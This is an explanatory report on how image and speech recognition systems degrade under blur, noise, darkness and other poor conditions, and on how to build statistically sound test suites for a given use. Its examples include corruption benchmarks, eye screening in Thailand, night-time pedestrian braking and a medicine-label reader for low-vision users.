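Suppose training on blur raises retention by 20 points on blurred pictures and 8 on noisy ones, while training on noise raises it by 25 points on noisy pictures and 10 on blurred ones. The overlap is ½ × (8 ÷ 25 + 10 ÷ 20) = 0.41. Negative results count as zero.

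They sorted the corruptions into six groups with similar patterns of overlap. Five have a clear theme (movement of pixels, blur, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour), and one is mixed. They then built thousands of random tests from these groups. For 21 classifiers, they compared the drop in accuracy on each test with the drop on five sets of natural images, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and sketches.

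| Corruptions in the test | Average correlation with natural images |
|---|---|
| 6, from two groups | 0.668 |
| 6, from three groups | 0.694 |
| 6, from all six groups | 0.716 |
| 12, from all six groups | 0.740 |
| 18, from all six groups | 0.748 |

The correlation also fell when some groups had many more corruptions than others, from 0.740 to as low as 0.680 for 12-corruption tests. ImageNet-C and the related ImageNet-P reached 0.702 and 0.650, both slightly below a typical balanced test with only six corruptions. However, they predicted results on ImageNetV2 better than the balanced tests did, and Laugros and colleagues don't know why.

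These much higher correlations aren't directly comparable with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, because Laugros and colleagues correlate the drops in accuracy without removing the part that clean accuracy predicts. Both drops start from the same clean accuracy, which makes them more similar, and a model with better training may do well on everything. With 21 classifiers, a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so the advantage over ImageNet-C is uncertain. As in the 204-model study, the natural images aren't degraded photographs. The advice about balance is still sensible, because a test with eight kinds of noise and one kind of blur mostly measures resistance to noise.

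### Pictures from a real camera

Researchers can produce real camera faults under controlled conditions. To build the ImageNet-ES dataset, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024, *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*) showed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen about 202,000 times. They switched two ceiling lamps on and off and varied the aperture, shutter speed and ISO, which sets how strongly the camera amplifies the signal. Each picture therefore has many real exposures as well as its original file.

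| Model | Original files | Average of 27 manual settings | Automatic exposure | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 50.2% | 32.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3% | 66.2% | 62.0% | 86.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 65.6% | 60.1% | 89.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 79.6% | 84.3% | 94.2% |

With the same scenes and camera, the ResNet-50 lost 6 points with the best setting and 54 with automatic exposure, so no single figure would describe its loss in low light. Baek and colleagues note that cameras are designed to set exposure to please human viewers, and that some of the pictures the model handled best looked too bright for a person to make out easily. A test that only alters finished image files can't show that the exposure setting is the problem.

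Baek and colleagues also tested whether training on artificial alterations helps with these camera pictures. Adding AugMix and DeepAugment raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4%, but its accuracy on the camera pictures went from 50.4% to 49.1%. The lack of any gain matters more than the small decline, which could be chance because all the test pictures come from 1,000 originals. Replacing half of the training pictures with real camera captures raised accuracy on the camera pictures from 49.6% to 55.8%, though some of that gain may be specific to this camera and screen.

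Differences in training may explain why this result appears to contradict Hendrycks and colleagues. Baek and colleagues only fine-tuned an existing network on 1,000 photographs, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used the alterations while training on ImageNet's 1.3 million. Baek and colleagues also tested a ready-made ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, DeepAugment and a larger training set. It scored 61.4% across the manual settings, 11.2 points more than the ordinary version. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the alterations and how much from the extra data.

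A screen is flat and, unlike most objects, emits light. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) describes ImageNet-ES Diverse as 192,000 pictures of objects that don't emit light, taken under six kinds of lighting. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these objects are printed photographs, so the lighting is more realistic than a screen's, but the scenes are still flat.

### Simulated and recorded noise

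Speech researchers have better pairs of real and simulated data. The CHiME-3 test set contains 1,320 recordings made in noisy places and 1,320 simulated ones, which the organisers made by mixing clean speech with noise from the same kinds of places. Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues reviewed the published results and ran new experiments in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches* (2017). They found that most methods for cleaning up and recognising speech performed consistently on real and simulated recordings.

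The exception was MVDR beamforming, which combines signals from several microphones to favour the speaker's direction. Earlier research had also found that such methods look misleadingly good in simulation. Simulation is riskier for methods that depend on details it leaves out. Here, the likely reason is that simulated speech reaches the microphones with predictable delays, while a real speaker moves and a real tablet has imperfect microphones.

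The closest match comes from *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017). Four people read 272 sentences in a flat and then read the same sentences in a studio. The researchers measured the echoes for each position in the flat and added them to the studio recordings. The table compares word error rates from this experiment with results from CHiME-3 and CHiME-4, which reuses the CHiME-3 recordings:

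| Test and system | Recorded | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, simple recogniser | 62.2% | 64.7% |
| Flat, better recogniser | 39.8% | 41.1% |
| CHiME-4, one microphone | 11.7% | 12.0% |
| CHiME-4, with an added description of the sound scene | 10.3% | 12.0% |
| CHiME-3, several microphones | 14.0% | 9.7% |
| CHiME-3, with a different way of representing the sound | 12.0% | 10.0% |

In the flat, the simulation was off by no more than 2.5 points and ranked the recognisers correctly. However, it modelled only one flat, and most of the difficulty came from echo rather than noise.

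In the CHiME-4 figures from *Scenario Aware Speech Recognition* (2021), the basic system has almost identical error rates on real and simulated recordings, but the added method made about 12% fewer errors on the real recordings and gave no benefit on the simulated ones. In the CHiME-3 figures from *Dereverberation of Autoregressive Envelopes for Far-field Speech Recognition* (2021), the change that lowered the error rate on real recordings by two points slightly raised it on simulated ones. A developer who tested only on simulated noise would have rejected both improvements. These are only two cases, and the wider review by Vincent and colleagues is stronger evidence, but they show that two tests with equal error rates may not detect the same improvements.

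The basic CHiME-3 system also did about equally well on real and simulated recordings in the development set (7.8% and 8.0%), but the large gap appeared in the test set. The two sets have different speakers, recorded on different buses and in different cafés. A tester who has checked a simulation against one group of recordings therefore can't assume it will match another.

According to *Rethinking Processing Distortions* (2024), real noisy recordings contain real reverberation and vary more in signal-to-noise ratio than simulated ones. People also speak louder and more carefully when it is noisy, whereas the simulation used speech from a quiet booth. In *On monoaural speech enhancement for automatic recognition of real noisy speech* (2022), adding only about three hours of real recordings to the training data lowered the word error rate on real noise from 21.2% to 17.2%.

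### Vision-language models

Current robustness tests for vision-language models, including the one by Saxena and colleagues, mostly follow the approach of ImageNet-C. In *EgoNight*, one of the few direct checks, rendered darkness lowered scores more than recorded darkness did. DarkQA's realism check compared only the images, not the models' errors.

*Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. The paper estimates the processing layer by which a vision-language model has passed on the information it needs from the image. The researchers used artificially degraded images to build a predictor of this layer, then compared its predictions with results on 543 real low-light photographs. In five models, the estimated layer was 2.25 to 2.57 layers earlier than predicted. This may be because real darkness affects the models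 differently, or because the researchers used a different intervention on the real photographs, which had no clean versions. The result concerns the models' internal processing, so it doesn't show whether artificial darkness overstates or understates their errors.

### Distortions that models already know

Distortions no longer test how a model handles unfamiliar inputs once they are in its training data, as blur and noise now are for models trained on web images. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) suggests that this exposure is why vision-language models are fairly robust to many common corruptions. If so, a high score on ImageNet-C may only show that a model was trained on images with these corruptions.

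Li and colleagues make this argument in the paper on LAION-C, named after LAION, a vast collection of web images. They offer three kinds of evidence:

1. A search of LAION easily turned up pictures that resemble every group of corruptions in ImageNet-C.
2. Current models do well on ImageNet-C, with average accuracy near or above 60%, but much worse on LAION-C.
3. A standard measure of the distance between image collections is about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

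The second point is weak by itself, since a test can be hard simply because its pictures have lost more information. To check that the pictures were solvable, Li and colleagues trained a large model on about 336,000 pictures with the LAION-C distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on pictures rebuilt from bent vertical lines, and from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with patches of other images, so most of the information was still there. The experiment also shows how much a model can gain from training on the distortions used in a test.

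Besides the lines, patches and mosaics, LAION-C has pictures with shifted strips and colours, behind geometric shapes, or with a checkerboard of bright and dark squares. Each distortion has five strengths. The test contains about 131,000 pictures in 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair. Li and colleagues ran 58 vision models on it.

Nineteen people also completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. In each trial, they saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on a category. The best models did about as well as the best people on the mosaics, shifted strips and vertical lines, although people beat every model on the strongest version of the lines. On the other three distortions, the best model did far better than people. Only a few years earlier, people had been much better than models at recognising distorted pictures.

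The comparison takes the best person and the best model separately for each condition. Each person did only 600 trials, or about 20 per condition if spread evenly, so the best of 19 human scores probably includes a good deal of luck. This favours the people, which makes the models' result more impressive. But people had little time, and they might have done better on the covered pictures with longer to look.

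Developers can also create the overlap themselves. Li and colleagues cite Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), who found that altering training images improved results on ImageNet-C because the alterations resembled its corruptions. Alterations with different names can change a picture in similar ways, so AugMix and DeepAugment may overlap with ImageNet-C even though Hendrycks and colleagues had stressed that they don't contain its corruptions. This could be one reason their method helped much more with artificial blur than with real blur.

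Familiar corruptions are still worth testing. A delivery company whose drivers photograph parcels in the rain needs a model that can read wet, blurred labels, and it doesn't matter to the company whether the model learned to do this from millions of similar pictures. The company would learn very little from a good score on mosaics. The training history matters when somebody uses the score on blur to predict how the model will handle something new, such as a damaged sensor that shifts part of every picture. The unnatural distortions in LAION-C are more informative for that purpose, because a model can't do well on them just by having seen them before.

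## What has happened when deployed systems met poor inputs?

Some products that work well in good conditions have done much worse in use. The evidence is strongest for pedestrian braking at night, because testers drove the same car models in daylight and in the dark, and crash statistics show the same pattern. In eye screening in Thailand, the program stayed accurate, but some photographs were too poor to grade. The US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance covers nine crashes and has raised concerns but not yet reached conclusions.

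### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, which can cause blindness if not treated in time. Thai clinics therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how a nurse assessed each photograph before sending it to an eye specialist, whose answer could take up to ten weeks. Most nurses felt comfortable judging whether the retina was damaged, but their skill varied. Google built a program that could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

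Researchers had already tested the program on Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compares it with human graders on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme. Unlike the images in most test sets, these came from the country and the kind of patient the program was meant for. But all of them were gradable, meaning clear enough for a diagnosis, so the test could measure how often the program was right when it had a usable picture, but not the answer rate, which is the share of patients who would get a result.

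Beede and colleagues then observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used the program. They found that several conditions in and around the clinics affected both the program's performance and the nurses' work. Room lighting, for example, matters for any camera that photographs the retina through the pupil. In a bright room the pupil narrows and lets less light through, so parts of the picture can come out dark. A clinic that can't darken the room will probably get more unusable pictures than a specialist's office with the same camera.

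A patient whose picture the program rejects still needs an answer. In a later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, patients were referred if their image was ungradable or showed signs of disease. A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease, and refers the 200 whose pictures the program rejects. Among the other 800, the program detects 95% of the people with the disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it.

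| | Patients | Referred | Referred patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program graded the picture | 800 | 148 | 76 |
| Program rejected the picture | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 348 | 96 |

The program gives the right result for 90.5% of the people it grades. But 252 people without the disease have to see a specialist, 180 of them only because of a bad photograph. The program misses four people with the disease. If half of the people with rejected photographs can't make the trip, another ten go undiagnosed, so the rejections leave more people undiagnosed than the wrong results do. A program can therefore reject photographs only when it should and still fail to give people a quick result near home.

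The later study covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, and retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The program's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. The clinics referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%, for disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight, so this figure is not the rejection rate for images.

The gap between laboratory and clinic in the Thai studies therefore came from what the earlier test measured, not from a drop in the model's accuracy. The studies also don't establish how much patients benefited. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the later study, lists several possible benefits as unanswered questions, including whether patients who get an immediate result are more likely to go to the specialist.

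### Pedestrian braking at night

Many new cars can detect a pedestrian in their path and brake if the driver doesn't. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, began rating these systems in daylight tests in 2019. Two years later, nearly half of the systems it tested earned the top rating, "superior".

IIHS then looked at real crashes. For the study described in IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), Jessica Cicchino examined nearly 1,500 crashes reported to the police and compared crash rates for the same vehicles with and without the system. She adjusted for headlight quality and for the drivers' age and gender. Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. For nearly 650 of the crashes, she also had details of the light, the speed limit and what the car was doing:

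| Conditions | Reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% |
| Night, without artificial lighting | none found |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | 34% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | none found |
| Car turning | none found |

The average of 27% is a poor guide to how many lives the system saves. According to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022), more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads. If the system prevents a third of fatal crashes in good light and none on unlit roads, it prevents at most about 22% of all fatal pedestrian crashes. This is a rough estimate, because fatal crashes also tend to happen at higher speeds.

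In the crash data, too, speed may be the reason the system failed on unlit roads. These are often fast roads, and the cars may have been going too fast to stop in time. The unlit crashes are also only part of a sample of 650, and a small benefit could easily go unnoticed in so few.

Track tests avoid both problems, because the testers set the speed and change only the light. IIHS ran its daytime test on eight small SUVs in full darkness on a covered track. Performance generally dropped enough to lower a "superior" rating to "advanced", the next one down, with high beams and to "basic" with low beams.

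The exception was a Volkswagen Taos, which detects pedestrians by radar alone. It did about as well in the dark as by day, but its daytime performance was the worst of the eight.

Sensors and headlights did not reliably indicate which cars would do well. The two cars that did best in the dark combined a camera with radar, but three others with the same combination did no better than the two with cameras alone. The two worst cars on low beams both had headlights that IIHS rates as good.

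Later that year, IIHS introduced an official night test and ran it on 23 midsize cars, SUVs and small pickups (*Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, IIHS, 2022). The track had to be darker than 1 lux, about the light of a full moon. An adult-sized dummy either crossed the road as the car approached at 12 or 25 mph, or moved along the edge of the lane as the car approached at 25 or 37 mph. IIHS repeated each test five times, with separate runs for high and low beams, and scored the average reduction in speed.

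By day, 19 of the 23 vehicles had earned one of the two highest ratings. At night, only 11 did, all of them among those 19. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in every test. Four vehicles earned no credit, and in several tests they hit the dummy after slowing only slightly or not at all.

These results are good evidence of a gap between performance in clean tests and performance in use. A buyer who saw only the daytime ratings would have greatly overestimated how well eight of these vehicles avoid pedestrians at night, when three quarters of pedestrian deaths occur. The comparison is imperfect because the night test leaves out a daytime scenario in which a child runs out from behind parked cars, and because IIHS calculated the night ratings for three vehicles with radar alone from daytime results. All the tests took place on dry roads, so they also provide little evidence about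 darkness combined with rain.

The 2022 results don't describe today's cars. IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* says the pedestrian rating now includes both day and night performance. Since 2026, a car has needed a good rating and the braking system as standard equipment to win the highest award, according to IIHS. The Tesla Model Y was one of the winners in September 2026 (IIHS, *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards*, 2026).

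### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating the same car and Tesla's other models over a different function, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began removing radar from the system in 2021, and at that time added software that is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

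The alleged defect is in this software. NHTSA suspects that FSD doesn't abstain soon enough, to borrow the term used for models that answer questions. The driver needs time to take over. At 60 mph, a car travels about 27 metres every second, so a driver warned one second before a crash can do very little.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after reports of four crashes, and in March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the first stage. By then there were nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA also revealed further crashes in which FSD either lost track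 of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA writes that these data "raise concerns", but it has not concluded that FSD is defective. According to Tesla's own analysis, a newer version of the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes. It probably would not have helped in the other six, and it might not have prevented even those three. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, and NHTSA plans to examine six more recent incidents as part of it. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the investigation as under way.

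This investigation concerns conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust, not ordinary darkness. A footnote in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, separates these conditions from darkness and general rain, which headlights and wipers can deal with. The investigation is therefore compatible with the Model Y's award, because a car can brake well for a dummy on a dark, dry track and still fail to detect that low sun has blinded its camera.

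The other two cases had a published result from good conditions to compare with, but here the regulator is still asking for one. In the letter, NHTSA requests the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear light, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test the warning software, and how often that software was right and wrong. With those figures, one could work out how much performance FSD loses in each condition. The crashes alone are consistent with FSD working much less well in poor visibility, but they don't establish it.

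If FSD raises an alarm at every patch of mist, it will soon annoy drivers, and they may start to ignore it, so more warnings would not automatically make it safer. NHTSA also asks Tesla about this trade-off, including changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking. It asks what testing supported a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The letter also lists public statements about FSD and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, posted that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to somebody who had written that it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Statements like this can change the conditions in which FSD is used, because a driver who believes them is more likely to leave it on in fog.

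### What a count of crashes leaves out

To turn the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles into a crash rate, we would need the distance the cars drove with FSD on in poor visibility. If they had driven a billion miles with FSD on, 1% of them in poor visibility, the rate would be 0.9 crashes per million miles. At 5%, it would be 0.18. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility, so somebody would still have to estimate the poor-visibility share from weather records or camera data.

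The nine crashes also can't show that poor visibility makes FSD more dangerous, because NHTSA selected them for poor visibility. If FSD had been on in 900 crashes altogether, and 1% of its miles were in poor visibility, one would expect nine crashes in poor visibility even if visibility made no difference. An investigator would need to count the crashes in clear conditions in the same way. To judge whether FSD is worse than a person, they would also need the crash rate for people driving through the same fog without it.

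The count is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD on, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Even with perfect records, nine crashes would be too few for a precise estimate. If crashes happen independently, a true average anywhere between about 4 and 17 could plausibly produce that count.

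The public knows even less than the regulator. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more fatal crashes in the US and questions how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. Even if a driver-assistance system was on during a crash, that does not show that the system caused it or that visibility contributed.

Sometimes it isn't clear that the system was on. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends, the driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. His statement is the main evidence that FSD was on, although the car's data logs could confirm it. The flashing lights may have interfered with the cameras, but nobody has established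 that. If his account is true, the car also failed to detect that he was asleep, a failure unrelated to visibility outside.

The systems with the most reported failures are not necessarily the ones that fail most often, because some failures are more likely to be noticed and recorded than others. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, while a patient who gives up after a rejected photograph may not appear in any record. A sentence invented by a speech recogniser can go unnoticed for years if nobody compares the transcript with the recording.

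### When people act on a doubtful match

A model's mistake is also hard to separate from the decision somebody makes because of it, as in face recognition on surveillance images. Suppose police use a grainy picture of a shoplifter to search for him among two million driving-licence photographs. The program scores every photograph for similarity to the picture and returns the ten with the highest scores.

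Suppose a face recognition program returns the ten people in a database who best match a blurry image of a shoplifter. If the shoplifter isn't in the database, all ten are innocent, no matter how good the program is. If he is in it, blur may lower his score so much that ten strangers rank above him. Requiring a minimum score removes some false matches, but even if only one comparison in a million wrongly passes, a search of two million photographs will produce two false matches on average.

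Suppose an officer arrests the first person on the list, and he is the wrong man. The program ranked him first in error, but the officer also made a mistake by treating a list of possible suspects as an identification. Showing his photograph to a shop assistant is a poor check, because the program picked him for his resemblance to the man in the picture, and the assistant may well agree that he looks like the thief. Phone records or an alibi would be much better evidence because they don't depend on his face.

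A tester can measure the program's part by searching for people who are known to be in the database, using pictures of different quality, and counting how often the right person appears on the list. A second set of searches, for people who are not in the database, shows how often the program suggests somebody anyway. Measuring the investigators' part requires police records of every search, what officers did with the results, and how many of the people they arrested were innocent. One wrongful arrest shows that the process can fail, but not how often the program is wrong on poor images or how often officers catch the error in time.

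## How should a test suite be built for a given use?

A test suite needs two sets of inputs. One is a random sample from actual use, which shows how often the system is right overall. The other has enough inputs from each condition that worries the tester, including conditions too rare to appear much in a random sample.

One example is an assistant that reads medicine labels for people with low vision. The user points a phone at a package and asks what it is, how strong the tablets are or when they expire. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the US who use AI tools to describe images. More than 45% said they mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label. One reported that a tool had given completely different names from those on the packet.

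The same team tested four vision-language models on 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind people. The best result was 98% of products identified in good photographs, 75% in poor ones and 69% in those with several faults at once. These figures are a useful warning, but they don't measure how accurately a model reads labels. The researchers left out photographs whose product they couldn't identify themselves, and a model can recognise a box of tablets without being able to read the dose.

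### Conditions, frequencies and costs

A tester can list the operating conditions by following the picture from the package to the answer. The package may be a flat box, a round bottle or shiny foil. The room may be dark, the hand may shake or cover the label, and the phone may compress the picture. The survey respondents thought bad framing, blur and the wrong distance did the most harm.

The list should include the product's own software. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) describes a test of four commercial models on seven eye charts, most of which show the letter E turned in different directions. One model scored 25 to 27 points lower in its consumer app than through its API, almost entirely because of errors on one direction. Seven charts are too few to predict the gap for medicine labels, but the result is a good reason to test the finished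 app.

Logs can show how often each condition occurs. The app can record just the brightness and sharpness of each photograph, so the logs don't have to contain the photographs themselves, which reveal people's illnesses. But logs miss people who gave up on the app because it failed in their dim kitchen. They also count some labels several times. Most people in the survey usually needed two or three photographs to get the information they wanted, so the tester has to decide whether a test item is one photograph or one attempt to read a label.

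Before launch there are no logs, so the tester needs a field sample. She can give volunteers packages with known contents and ask them to photograph them at home, at the times they normally take their medicine. She then knows the right answer even when a photograph is unreadable.

Existing collections give a rough idea of what to expect. Garg and colleagues started with 14,398 photographs that contained text and that most online workers could still describe. In 38% of them, at least four of five workers noticed the same kind of fault, and only 18% were nearly free of faults. They also cite a study of 265 photographs of medicine packages, of which only 46% were legible. If today's users do no better, more than half of the photographs a label reader receives will be illegible, and it should decline to read them.

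Errors differ even more in the harm they do than in how often they occur. Misreading the manufacturer's name rarely matters, but reading 5 mg as 50 mg could kill somebody. The tester should therefore score the name, strength, instructions and expiry date separately. If 2% of photographs show a medicine that is dangerous at the wrong dose, a random sample of 500 contains only about ten of them, so the tester has to seek out more.

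### Combinations of conditions

Four factors with three levels each make 3⁴ = 81 combinations, or cells. Nine well-chosen cells are enough to include every pair of levels:

| Cell | Light | Focus | Package | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bright | sharp | box | upright |
| 2 | bright | slight blur | bottle | sideways |
| 3 | bright | strong blur | foil | cut off |
| 4 | dim | sharp | bottle | cut off |
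| 5 | dim | slight blur | foil | upright |
| 6 | dim | strong blur | box | sideways |
| 7 | dark | sharp | foil | sideways |
| 8 | dark | slight blur | box | cut off |
| 9 | dark | strong blur | bottle | upright |

Any two columns contain each of the nine pairs of levels once. This requires at least nine cells. Four factors form six pairs of factors, each with nine pairs of levels, for a total of 54. Each cell contains six of them, and 54 ÷ 6 = 9.

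Software testers call such a list a covering array. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies the idea to machine learning and measures test coverage as the share of valid combinations of t factors that appear in a set. With t = 2, the nine cells have 100% coverage.

With t = 3, coverage is only a third, because the nine cells contain 36 of the 108 possible combinations of levels from three factors. The suite will miss a failure that occurs only on round bottles in dim light with slight blur, because cell 5, which combines dim light with slight blur, uses a foil package. Covering all 108 combinations takes 27 cells.

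The tester also can't tell from the nine cells why a model failed. A low score in cell 5 could be due to the foil, the dim light, or both together, and the tester has to add cells that change one factor at a time to find out.

The evidence for testing small combinations of inputs comes mainly from ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of failures, though pairs alone may find fewer. Ordinary software also tends to fail every time it meets a combination that triggers a fault, so one test per combination may be enough. But a vision model may get one dimly lit bottle right and the next wrong, so each combination needs many photographs. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification*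 (2023) notes that other researchers have criticised some uses of combinatorial testing in deep learning.

Light and blur vary continuously, so the tester has to divide them into levels, and a failure can lie between two levels. The paper on autonomous vehicles recommends adding random tests to catch failures the array misses. For the label reader, the random sample from actual use can do this.

### How many photographs are enough?

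To estimate accuracy in one condition, the tester needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

independent items, where p is the expected accuracy and m is the margin of error for a 95% confidence interval. For an accuracy of 95% and a margin of 2 points, n is about 456. The poor conditions need more, because p × (1 − p) grows as accuracy falls towards 50%. At 75% accuracy, the same margin takes about 1,800 items.

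With 456 photographs per cell, the nine cells need 4,104 photographs and all 81 would need 36,936. The tester can use fewer photographs by starting with 100 per cell. If accuracy is 95%, this gives a margin of error of about 4 points, which is too wide to compare two good apps but narrow enough to find a cell where accuracy has fallen to 60%. The tester can then collect more for the cells that look bad or matter most.

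Dangerous errors should be so rare that a test may find none, but finding none doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on r of about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If a model gives no wrong doses in 300 photographs, its rate of wrong doses is probably below 1%. To lower the bound to one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 photographs with no wrong doses.

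These numbers apply only to independent items. Ten altered copies of one photograph show the same package, print and angle. If the name on the box is unusual, the model may get all ten wrong for the same reason. Write k for the number of copies and ρ for the correlation between their results. Then

effective number of items = total number of items ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Ten copies each of 46 photographs make 460 items, but with ρ = 0.5 they give only as much information as about 84 independent items, and the margin grows from 2 points to almost 5. If all the copies of a photograph always succeed or fail together, they give only as much as 46. Several photographs by the same person, or of the same bottle, cause a milder form of the same problem, so 456 photographs from ten volunteers are much weaker evidence than 456 from 200 volunteers.

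Using the same photographs in different conditions makes the comparison more precise, as with any paired test, but doesn't enlarge the sample.

### What to report

Suppose the tester collects 456 independent photographs for each of three conditions. The shares and accuracies below are those of the invented medicine-label app from earlier, now with wrong answers and abstentions counted separately:

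| Condition | Share of use | Right | Wrong | Abstained, readable label | Abstained, unreadable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 95% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Dim | 25% | 80% | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Dark or blurred | 15% | 55% | 9% | 11% | 25% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 85.3% | 3.0% | 6.6% | 5.3% |

The standard error of the total accuracy is

√( sum over conditions of w² × a × (1 − a) ÷ n )

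where w is a condition's share, a its accuracy and n its number of photographs. This gives 85.3% ± 1.7 points for a 95% interval. But the shares are estimates too. If they come from a field sample of 200 independent photographs, the margin grows to about 2.6 points, and collecting more test photographs would do little to reduce it.

The worst condition needs its own line in the summary, because the weighted total hides it. The app gives a wrong answer for 9% of the dark or blurred photographs, compared with 3% overall. Its 55% accuracy on those photographs understates its performance, since at least a quarter of the labels were unreadable and the app was right to decline them.

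The report should also give the blind baseline, which is the app's score with the photograph withheld. A user who asks "Is this my ibuprofen?" is usually holding the ibuprofen, so an app that always answers "yes" would score well on such questions. Without the photograph, a good label reader should decline to answer nearly every time. The tester should also record the app's version and the test date, since a provider can change the model behind the app.

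The acceptance threshold has to be set before the test, because with three conditions and four kinds of result, someone who wants to launch the app could otherwise pick a figure that looks good enough. A clear rule would require the upper 95% bound on the rate of wrong names and strengths to be below 1% in every condition.

How strict such a rule is depends on the sample size. With 456 photographs per condition, the app passes only if it makes no such errors, because even one puts the bound slightly above 1%. An app with a true error rate of 0.2% in every condition would fail about 94% of the time, because it would have to make no errors across all 1,368 photographs. With 3,000 photographs per condition, the same app would make about six errors in each and could make up to 20 and still pass. Before choosing the threshold, the tester should calculate how often a good app would fail, because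 a strict rule with a small sample will reject good apps mostly by chance.

### Unknown and changing frequencies

If the tester doesn't know what share of inputs comes from each condition, she can say only that overall accuracy lies between 55% and 95%, the results for the worst and best conditions. She can usually narrow this range by trying several plausible mixes. If winter shifts the shares to 45% clear, 30% dim and 25% dark or blurred, accuracy falls to 80.5%. If the summer shares are 70%, 20% and 10%, it rises to 88%.

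She can also ask which mix of photographs would make the app unacceptable. If the app has to be right 80% of the time and a quarter of the photographs are dim, it passes as long as no more than about 28% are dark or blurred. Deciding whether 28% is plausible is much easier than estimating the exact share.

When a tester publishes results for each condition rather than only a total, others can reweight them by how often each condition occurs in their own use, without running a new test. Reweighting doesn't help with conditions that were absent from the suite, such as a new kind of packaging, so the developer should keep taking small random samples after launch.

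### Training towards the suite

Once a suite is public, developers can improve their scores on it without improving the product as much. Training on dim photographs of medicine bottles is reasonable, because users will take such photographs, but it becomes a problem when the model learns the 200 specific packages in the test.

The tester can publish part of the suite for development and keep the rest private. The two parts should share no packages or volunteers, since an app could remember a bottle from one photograph and recognize it in another. If scores rise on the public part but not on the private one, the developer has probably fitted the app to the public part.

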